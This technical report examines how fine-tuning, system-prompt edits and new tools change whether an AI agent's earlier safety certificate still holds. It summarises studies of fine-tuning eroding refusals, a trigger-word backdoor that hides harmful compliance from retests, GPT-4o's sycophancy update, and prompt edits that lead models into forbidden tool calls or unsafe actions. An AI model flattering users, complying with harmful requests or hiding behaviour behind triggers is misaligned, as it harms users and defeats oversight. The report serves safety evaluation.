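# How the kind of update to an AI agent decides which safety evidence still holds

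## What a safety certificate for an AI agent covers, and what an update changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. For example, the model looks up an order or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses the next action, until the task is finished. Companies test agents for safety before letting them work with customers or company records, but they keep changing the agents afterwards by retraining the model on new examples, rewriting its instructions, or connecting it to another system. After each change, they have to decide how much of the earlier testing still counts. Repeating every test is slow and expensive because somebody has to judge each result, but repeating none means assuming that the new version behaves like the old one.

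Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and the evaluation is valid until the next update, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). At an update, there are two versions to compare: the *incumbent*, which is now in use, and the *candidate*, the updated version that would replace it. Safety evidence from the incumbent *carries over* if it remains valid for the candidate.

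### The agent configuration

The model is only one part of what testers test. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses "model" for the language model itself, which has no memory between calls and cannot act on its own. It uses "agent" for that model plus a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, passes on tool calls and manages the text the model sees at each step. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, which has a particular user, interaction history, set of tools and memory. Two instances of the same agent can behave differently.

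An *agent configuration* is everything that determines an agent's behaviour: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the prompts, tools, permissions and memory, and the code that connects them. The *update mechanism* is the part through which a developer changes the agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists prompts, memory schemas, retrieval strategies, tool interfaces and routing rules among the things that can change while the model stays the same.

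Wiedmann and colleagues varied five aspects of a coding agent across 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks, and the information given to the agent affected its results more than the size of the model did. A test result reported with only the model's name is therefore incomplete. Reynolds (2026) describes the mistake that follows in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A developer tests one system and a customer uses a different one, but the difference is overlooked because both call their system "the model".

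### A certificate from 300 clean episodes

An online shop, for example, uses an agent to answer customers. The agent can read orders, change a delivery address and hand a case to a human colleague, but it cannot pay refunds. The shop draws 300 requests at random from its traffic, runs the agent once on each, and checks every episode for failures. A failure is any action that breaks the shop's rules, such as giving one customer's address to another. The shop finds none.

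If the agent really failed on a share *p* of requests, the chance of 300 clean episodes in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1% that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance comes to exactly 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 harmless responses to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a 1% harm rate. The 95% describes the procedure, in that an agent that fails more often than the bound would get through 300 episodes without a failure less than one time in twenty.

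The shop can now issue a *certificate*, a statement that a named configuration's failure rate is no higher than a stated limit, under stated test conditions and with a stated confidence. Chan and colleagues use the word for any claim about an agent that others can verify and revoke, including which tools it can reach and how much autonomy its user has granted it. They doubt that anyone can usefully bound whether an agent will *ever* break a safety constraint. The shop's certificate is a weaker claim, since it only limits the failure rate under the test conditions.

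The rate is only an average over the *test distribution*, the population of requests from which the shop drew its 300. If 2% of customers try to trick the agent, nearly half of them could succeed and the agent would still satisfy the certificate. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling, as well as on the model.

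The arithmetic is also valid only if the 300 episodes are independent draws, a condition that is easily violated. *τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and act on a database, and only 26 of its original 50 airline tasks survived a later check for errors. Running those 26 tasks twelve times each would yield 312 episodes but only 26 distinct situations. Three hundred episodes without a failure are also weak evidence about rare disasters. To bound the failure rate at one in 10,000, the shop would need roughly 30,000 episodes without a failure. A single failure among its 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

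### The carry-over inequality

Suppose the shop now has a candidate. Every failure of the candidate falls on an input where the incumbent failed too, or on one where it did not. So

P(candidate fails) = P(both fail) + P(candidate fails, incumbent does not)

and since both cannot fail more often than the incumbent fails,

P(candidate fails) ≤ P(incumbent fails) + P(candidate fails, incumbent does not).

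An updated agent's failure rate is at most the old agent's failure rate, which the certificate covers, plus the rate of new failures that the update introduces. The update is safe to the extent that somebody can show this second rate to be small. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls it the negative flip rate and defines it as the share of all inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) instead divides by the inputs that the old model got right, which doubles the figure if the old model was right half the time. The bound above uses the first definition.

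If the two versions make the same decision on an input, they either both fail or both succeed, so new failures can occur only where they disagree. The second term of the inequality can therefore be no larger than the *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs on which their decisions differ. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, likewise states that two models' average losses differ by at most the disagreement rate times the largest possible loss, which is 1 when an outcome is pass or fail. A computer can count disagreements on ordinary traffic without anyone judging which version was right.

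Comparing the candidate with the incumbent saves work when nobody has to judge the new episodes. Suppose the two agree on all of 3,000 fresh requests. To keep 95% confidence overall, the shop computes each of its two bounds at 97.5%. The bound on the incumbent's failure rate rises to 1.2% and the bound on disagreement is 0.12%, so the candidate's failure rate is at most about 1.35%. If people have to judge the new episodes anyway, the comparison gains nothing, because 300 episodes of the candidate without a failure bound its failure rate at 1%, while adding two 300-episode bounds together gives 2.4%.

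The inequality has premises:

- Both failure rates refer to the same inputs, drawn from the same test distribution.
- "Failure" means the same thing for both versions.
- The runs can be paired, so that a tester can tell which failures are new. For an agent the input is a whole starting situation: the request, the state of the database, and whatever governs the simulated customer. Once the versions give different replies, their conversations part ways, so the comparison belongs at the end of the episode.

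The shortcut through disagreement also requires Balachandran's assumption that the loss depends on the input only through the prediction. This excludes open-ended text that a judge has to grade. For the shop, the "decision" being compared must include everything used to define failure. For example, two episodes may both end with a changed address even though the agent checked the customer's identity in only one of them.

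Reynolds requires two studies to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period before their conclusions are combined, unless separate evidence accounts for any difference. The carry-over inequality accounts for a difference in object, but the other four must still match.

### Two runs of the same agent

Agents do not do the same thing every time. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and so an unchanged agent can succeed on a request in the morning and fail on it in the afternoon. Take an agent that fails with probability 10% on every input, and run it twice. The runs disagree when exactly one of them fails:

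0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

*Self-disagreement* is the rate at which one unchanged version differs from itself between runs. It loosens the bound that the inequality gives. If the shop treats a second run of the same version as a "candidate", that candidate shows new failures on 9% of inputs, and the inequality bounds its failure rate at 19% when the true rate is 10%. The bound is still correct, but the extra 9 percentage points come from noise, not from an update.

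The amount of noise depends on how failures are spread across inputs. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of inputs and never on the rest has a 10% failure rate but zero self-disagreement. At an overall failure rate of 10%, self-disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 18%, and only repeated runs will reveal it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on *τ-bench* and on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. They score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. A 90% success rate gives a score of 0.64, which corresponds to 18% self-disagreement. Consistency was low across all the models, even though the team had set the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero wherever the model allowed it. The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from sources such as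 rounding and the way servers group requests into batches.

Other studies also found that results vary when the system being tested stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six agent configurations on a set of software-engineering tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same configuration, and runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. In the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found that changing how requests to an unchanged model were batched altered the substance of 11–21% of its open-ended chat replies. They could certify some updates on multiple-choice questions, but none on open-ended replies.

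The 3,000 requests without a single disagreement were therefore an idealisation. Usama and Qadir treat self-disagreement as a floor that no certificate on raw decisions can go below. To find out what an update did, a tester first has to run the incumbent against itself.

### Fine-tuning, a prompt edit and a refund tool

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the shop trains its model on transcripts of especially polite replies. The weights take part in producing every word, so the update can alter the response to any input, including requests where manners have nothing to do with the danger. No firewall separates the weights that carry safety training from the rest, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts it, and earlier experiments that Usama and Qadir cite found that narrow fine-tuning can erode that training. The shop cannot assume that any of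 its 300 results still stands. It can, however, run the same 300 requests again, since the tools, the possible actions and the meaning of failure are all as before. What it lacks is a value for the second term of the inequality, and the old inputs are a reasonable place to look for one. (A certificate that rests only on what the tools permit, whatever the model asks of them, can survive even a swap of models.)

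The second update does not change the weights. The shop instructs the agent to offer help with returns before it says goodbye, by adding a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the shop's software places before each conversation. Every call to the model now has a different context, so here too any response may change. But a developer can read the whole edit and delete a single sentence, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one lesson from a set of weights. The length of an edit does not reliably indicate its effect. In the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, instructions to verify the answer hardly changed how the agents checked their work, while added information about the task had the largest effect of any factor varied.

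Third, the shop gives the agent a tool that pays refunds. The incumbent could not pay refunds, so none of the 300 episodes contains one. With zero trials of this action, (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 whatever *p* is, so the data cannot rule out any failure rate, even 100%. If the candidate uses the tool on 10% of requests and otherwise behaves as before, the inequality only limits its overall failure rate to 11%, the old 1% plus the 10% that would fail if every refund did. To bring the upper bound on the refund failure rate below 1%, the shop needs 299 refund episodes without a failure. It would have to run about 3,000 ordinary requests to collect that many, or write refund cases on purpose. The risk is realistic, since Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on *τ-bench* for every model they tested.

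Adding the refund tool also calls the certificate's premises into question. The definition of failure must now cover wrong amounts and wrong recipients, which the original testers had no reason to include. The inputs may also change, because customers who learn that the agent pays refunds will ask for more of them, some dishonestly. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) treats this as a general problem, since deploying an edit can change the distribution on which testers judge it. The tool can also affect episodes that never call it, because its description is normally added to the text that the model reads, so adding a tool is a prompt edit too. The old requests are still worth running again, but they cannot replace tests of refunds.

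### Looking at the results more than once

New evidence about a candidate usually arrives one episode at a time, and developers monitor it as it comes in. Balachandran notes that deployment software polls a test continuously and acts as soon as the test returns a verdict. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a sample size the tester chose beforehand, so it does not allow for this continuous checking.

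Suppose the candidate fails slightly more than 1% of the time, and the shop will approve it once the ordinary 95% upper bound on its failure rate drops to 1%. That takes 299 episodes with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. A tester who commits to 299 episodes in advance will wrongly approve this candidate about 5% of the time. Another tester checks the bound at 299 episodes and, if it is still too high, continues to 473 and then to 628. This tester's chance of wrongly approving the candidate rises to about 7.6% by the second check and 9.3% by the third, because each check is another chance for an unusually low number of failures to bring the bound down to 1%.

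A *confidence sequence* is a running bound on the failure rate. With 95% confidence, the true rate stays within it from the first episode onwards, so the tester can check as often as she likes and stop at any time. She can build one by imagining a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against the claim that the failure rate is *p*. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding 20 coins. The tester can therefore rule out any rate against which the gambler has reached 20 coins.

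Usama and Qadir's formula works this way, with bets spread evenly over all possible failure rates. After *t* episodes without a failure, the gambler holds 1 / ((*t* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*t*) coins. Setting this equal to 20 for the shop's 300 episodes gives a bound of about 2.9% on the failure rate, against 1% for the ordinary test. To reach 1%, the shop would need about 980 clean episodes instead of 299, because this bound has to hold whenever the shop chooses to look.

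Even this protects only one comparison. If the shop tests twenty bad candidates over the years, and each has an independent 5% chance of being approved, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will be. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) handles such a series by dividing a single *error budget*, the total probability of wrong approvals allowed over all the updates, among the comparisons that may arise.

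## Fine-tuning on harmless data: how a weight update disturbs safety results

Developers usually fine-tune on examples that contain nothing dangerous, such as the shop's transcripts of polite replies. The company that built the model has normally already given it *safety training*, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether safety training survives fine-tuning, mostly by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after.

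### The original experiment

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. One pass through Alpaca raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly raised it somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. The system prompt was the same before and after fine-tuning, so the new weights must account for the difference.

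Fine-tuning raised Llama-2's harmful answers from one to 53 out of 330. If the 330 prompts had been drawn at random, the single original failure would have supported a certificate that the failure rate was at most about 1.4%. At least 52 of the 53 failures are new, so the second term of the carry-over inequality is nearly 16%.

Safety degraded more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, and higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the results worse. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data helped, but the best mixture still left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.7%, more than three times its original rate.

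Training data written by an attacker did far more harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its harmful response rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues also trained a version to comply with harmful requests only when three trigger words followed them. Its harmful response rate was 4.2% on the plain test instructions and 63.3% with the trigger words added, so a developer who reran the old test would have seen almost nothing wrong.

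These rates apply only to harmful requests, but the shop's certificate averages over all requests. If 1% of its customers make harmful requests, a rise from 5.5% to 31.8% on those adds about 0.26 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The shop's 300 random requests would include about three harmful ones, too few to reveal the change.

### How far the results move by chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how repeatable such measurements are. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each of two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with safety-related questions removed. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Each run made five passes through the data (*epochs*), and the team saved the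 model after every pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Including a control experiment, this produced 150 saved models.

The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Its score is the share of requests that a model fulfils, as judged by another language model. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination of model and data, and further epochs either raised it again or left it at the higher level. (Qi and colleagues had found a slight fall with more epochs, so the effect of training for longer is unsettled.)

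The size of the rise depended on details that a developer would normally ignore, such as the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single saved model. One fine-tuned Llama scolded the user for a hateful request on one run and wrote the hateful text on another. This variation was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals, which suggests that a tester who measures it only on the original model may underestimate it for the fine-tuned one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average score but had no visible effect on Mistral's.

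In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on the same questions but with answers it had written itself. The score rose only slightly by the end of training, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it had fallen. The new content therefore seems to cause most of the damage, and the training process little of it. The choice of harmless examples also matters, according to earlier work reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). Fraser and colleagues cite a finding that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm.

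Two features of the study weaken its evidence on how much safety a model loses. First, the judge measured whether a model fulfilled a request, and an answer can do that without being harmful. When asked for political insults, one Llama model made a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfilment. Second, the paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to versions without the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral put on their tuned assistants. If the team started from those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise in fulfilled requests could come from their learning to answer questions at all. The results on random variation do not depend on which versions the team used. The Llama-2-7b-Chat results of Qi and colleagues are better evidence of safety loss, since Meta had trained that model extensively to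 refuse.

### What a single retest tells the developer

If a developer ships the exact weights she tested, she does not need to account for variation between seeds. Her result describes the model customers will use, apart from the ordinary noise of a finite test.

The result does not carry over to the next model she trains the same way. Suppose she repeats the training each month with a new seed and equivalent data. Ignoring ties, the next model has a one-in-two chance of being worse than a single earlier one, and a one-in-six chance of being worse than all of five earlier ones. She would need 19 earlier models to bring that chance down to one in twenty. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, so 19 runs would cost roughly $330 to $720 before any testing. An agent that retrains itself runs the same risk each time.

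Comparisons between training methods are even less reliable. If a developer adds a safety measure and the score falls from 82% to 73%, the change may be due only to a different random seed. If she trains five models and ships the one with the best score, that score probably makes the model look safer than it is, because she chose it partly by luck. She needs to test the chosen model on new requests.

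### Later models, and agents that act through tools

The effect also appears with narrower training data and newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school math problems substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did.

Agents can cause harm through their actions as well as their text. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless demonstrations of navigating the web or solving tasks by writing code. They then gave the agents harmful tasks and recorded how many the agents completed and how many they refused.

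| Model | Type of task | Completed, before → after | Refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
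| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Completion of harmful tasks rose in every row, but fewer refusals cannot explain all of the increase. On web tasks, Qwen refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks. Before training, it had neither refused nor completed 83% of the harmful tasks. The untrained web agents succeeded at only 2–5% of ordinary tasks, so their apparent safety was largely incompetence, which training is meant to remove. A safety result for an agent that fails at most of its work is a poor guide to the safety of a more capable successor.

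Refusals did weaken in other rows of the table, and Hahm and colleagues traced how. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama on the web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model was much more likely to open with words that start the task. When the team forced the agent's replies to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The paper gives two completion rates, 62% and 76%, for what appears to be the same fine-tuned Llama agent on harmful web tasks, so single figures in the table call for the same caution as results from single seeds.

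Both studies fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, with opposite results. Fraser and colleagues found that it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's log, the company had checked the new model against its usage policy before releasing it to them. Hahm and colleagues found that it carried out more harmful code tasks. The studies used different training data, and a check aimed at harmful text might also miss harmful actions.

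*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) offers evidence to the contrary. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, where the request is legitimate but a careless action can do damage. The team expected later training for helpfulness to degrade safety dramatically, as it had in chat, but concluded that safety training may persist. It is thus well established that fine-tuning erodes refusals in small chat models, but its effect on how carefully agents handle legitimate requests is less clear. Hahm and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which are well behind those that companies deploy in late 2026.

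### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also put a weight update through its full review and still release a worse model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that began to reach users on 24 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

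The update came from reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses with reward signals and makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

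The new version generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets, including those of behaviour, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

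Repeating the incumbent's tests more often would not have helped, because they did not measure sycophancy. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update had trained the model on thumbs ratings, and OpenAI lists the same kind of rating among the measures it uses in such tests. If the model had learned to win approval, it would tend to score well on that measure.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm but created another new configuration with little testing behind it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which it had already observed in use. The rollback took about 24 hours.

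The weights may not have been the only cause. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes an OpenAI employee saying that the system prompt at launch had "unintended behavior effects". A leaked copy of that prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Fortune (2025) also reports a comparison of the leaked prompts. In its longer account, OpenAI blames the training and mentions the system prompt only as a remedy. If the weights and the system prompt both changed at launch, the public record does not show how much each contributed.

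### Keeping an update inside a certified region

A rollback replaces the new version with the old one. The old version can also limit what an update may do in the first place. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region around the incumbent's weights in which every possible model meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the original task. In its simplest form, the region is a box that gives each weight θᵢ a lower and an upper limit:

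Lᵢ ≤ θᵢ ≤ Uᵢ

The developer then trains on the new data. If training pushes a weight past its limit, she moves it back to the limit. The guarantee depends only on the final weights, so it holds for any training data and method.

To certify the box, the method feeds a test example through the network with a range in place of each weight. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 2, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Each layer passes its range to the next, and the method checks the worst case at the output. A box that contained only the old weights would be safe but would permit no update, so an optimiser enlarges the box for as long as the worst case over all test examples still meets the requirement.

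The test examples are a sample, so the guarantee also needs a statistical margin. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy on the original task, the worst model in the box must score about 93.9% on the sample.

The ranges widen from layer to layer. In a chain of 20 weights that may each move by 10%, the output can be anywhere from 0.12 to 6.7 times its original value. In real networks, the computed ranges are also wider than the true ones, and the gap grows with depth and width. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up practically frozen.

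Their experiments stay within these limits. They certified a digit classifier with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. For image recognition they used ResNet18, a standard network, but updated only its last layer after the first task. For hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, they used a frozen large language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and certified only the single linear layer that classified those numbers. The certificate covers accuracy on the earlier classification task. The shop could use the method for a small filter that flags abusive messages, but nobody has shown that it gives a useful guarantee for all the weights of a model that writes replies and calls tools.

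### Estimating failures too rare to count

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, and its failures may then become too rare to measure. If a developer sees no failures in 2,800 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.1%, and the true rate could be just below that or a thousand times lower. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates such rates using the *base model*, the model from before the fine-tuning.

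In the main example, Qwen3-8B completes a function that compares two secret tokens. A plain equality test can leak information through its running time, so the safe answer is a comparison that always takes the same time. After fine-tuning on secure code, the model writes the plain test less often. Counting failures directly in both the original and fine-tuned models took a few hundred thousand runs.

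The method first *amplifies* the failure by reversing the fine-tuning. At each step of writing, both models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The method combines them:

p_α(token) ∝ p_base(token) × (p_base(token) / p_tuned(token))^α

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the base model. Positive values go past the base model, in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the base model picks the unsafe one 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.1%. The probability of the unsafe token rises to about 9% at α = 1 and about 51% at α = 2, so failures that almost never occurred become easy to collect.

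Next, the developer chooses a value of α for the measurement. Failures are still scarce if α is too low, but if it is too high, nearly every output fails and the failure rate stops responding to α. To find a good value, the developer generates outputs at several values of α and measures how far each distribution has moved from the base model's, which doesn't require judging which outputs are failures. The developer then uses the shape of the resulting curve to pick a point just before the failure rate should level off, which was α = 4.5 in the example.

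The last step *estimates* the original rates. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or 12.1%. For each failing output, the two models' probabilities also show how quickly that exact text becomes more likely as α rises. The average over the failures gives the slope *s* of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the slope stays the same all the way down, the fine-tuned model's rate is

12.1% × e^(−5.5*s*)

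because α = −1 lies 5.5 steps below the measurement. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, this comes to about 0.003%, and the base model's rate, 4.5 steps below, to about 0.014%. One batch of judged outputs thus yields both rates, and with them an estimate of whether the fine-tuning helped. A slope 10% lower would more than double the estimate for the fine-tuned model.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 fell within a factor of three. Of the other four, one was about five times too high and one about eight times too low. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a certificate because they make the model look safer than it is. As a cross-check, the method also reweights the same failures to produce a second estimate, but in the case that was eight times too low, the second estimate was even lower.

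The developer needs an automatic rule for recognising the failure and the full token probabilities of both models, which a company has for its own models and anyone has for open ones. The base model can be an earlier stage of fine-tuning instead of the original release. For longer pieces of code, where the original model failed too often, the team used an earlier and a later stage of one fine-tuning run.

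The evidence covers one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The result is an estimate without a guaranteed upper limit, so the shop could not use it in the carry-over inequality as it would a 95% bound. The method also works only if the fine-tuning changed the likelihood of the failure in question. Training on secure code plainly changes the likelihood of insecure code, but someone would first have to check whether training on the shop's polite transcripts changed the likelihood of misdirected addresses.

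## Editing the system prompt while the model stays fixed

A prompt edit is easier to read and undo than a change to the weights, but it can have a large effect. In experiments on models from 2025 and 2026, adding a few sentences often changed safety results by tens of percentage points.

### How much a few sentences change

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for work in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and tried to get them to make forbidden tool calls, such as a query for patient records. They tested each model with three versions of the system prompt: a base prompt alone, the base prompt plus three sentences telling the model to check that an action was authorised, and the base prompt plus three sentences urging it to call tools proactively. A program checked whether the model attempted a forbidden call. The share of safe runs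 varied across the three versions by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. Even with the instruction to check authorisation, models refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway in 219 runs.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found a still larger effect from adding a single sentence to the prompt. In each of 100 short scenarios, an agent has already taken three harmful steps and must choose among two safe and two unsafe next actions. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe action. When an added sentence required the agent to stay consistent with the strategy in its history, they chose unsafe actions in 96, 91 and 98 scenarios, respectively. The sentence had little effect on some smaller models.

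When all the earlier steps were safe, no model chose an unsafe action in more than 8% of scenarios, even with the sentence added to the system prompt. A developer who tested the edit only on safe histories would therefore have found little wrong with it. The percentages may not apply to agents in real use, because the scenarios offered four fixed choices and no real tools, and the models' step-by-step reasoning was turned off wherever the provider allowed it.

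Prompts written for safety also have a cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses either kind. If *H* is the share of harmful requests it refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, the two measures are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

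where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means more refusals. Across 13 models, *c* averaged 0.55 under prompts that put answering first and 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first, and it moved in the same direction for every model. Prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on *d′*. For a model with a *d′* of 2.35, this change in *c* raises refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, but it also raises refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. A test containing only harmful requests would show just the improvement. The evidence comes mainly from ten open models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

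Safety reminders help most agents, but *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that the benefit varies with the model and the type of risk. Removing instructions can make agents less safe. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), replacing a strict prompt with a minimal one raised the rate of unsafe actions by phone-operating agents from 9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 8.5% to 21.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but barely changed it for Kimi 2.5. The two conditions used different reference answers, which may account for some of the rise.

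*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing only the wording of an automated judge's prompt shifted measured rates of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. A developer comparing two versions of an agent must therefore keep the judge's prompt fixed, or the difference she measures may come from her change to the judge.

### Testing, undoing and repairing an edit

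In *Safe Personal RSI*, Pei, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure they developed for deciding whether to adopt a prompt edit to Kicker, a personal health assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which they restrict to changes in the prompt. The prompt consists of named blocks, such as one that describes the assistant's role. An update may change these blocks, but the weights, runtime code and tools stay fixed.

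The test suite has 29 cases. In 28 of them, the owner asks for something ordinary, such as help with the inbox, and outside content pressures the assistant to go beyond what the owner has allowed. For example, in one case an email claims that a reimbursement depends on forwarding a medical summary, and in another a buyer offers 70% of the asking price. The remaining case is a control in which the owner has authorised sharing health information. The assistant can save drafts but cannot send them. The team uses 16 cases to develop updates and the other 13 only for the final evaluation. It had used those 13 in earlier exploration, so they are not a fully independent test.

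The procedure runs the incumbent and the candidate on the development cases and looks for violations that only the candidate commits, which are the new failures in the carry-over inequality. It also looks for violations that the candidate shares with the incumbent, since these are still weaknesses. It then repeats failing cases, normally up to three times, and confirms a failure if most of the repeats fail.

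To find the cause, the procedure temporarily undoes part of the edit and reruns the failing cases. One test edit, called *autonomy*, encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers and keep its reports short. On cases about unauthorised commitments, Qwen3-14B failed in 30% of runs with the old prompt and 82% with the edit. Undoing the edit brought the rate back to 34%, so the edit very probably caused the rise. These percentages are only rough estimates because the procedure selected which cases to rerun as it went.

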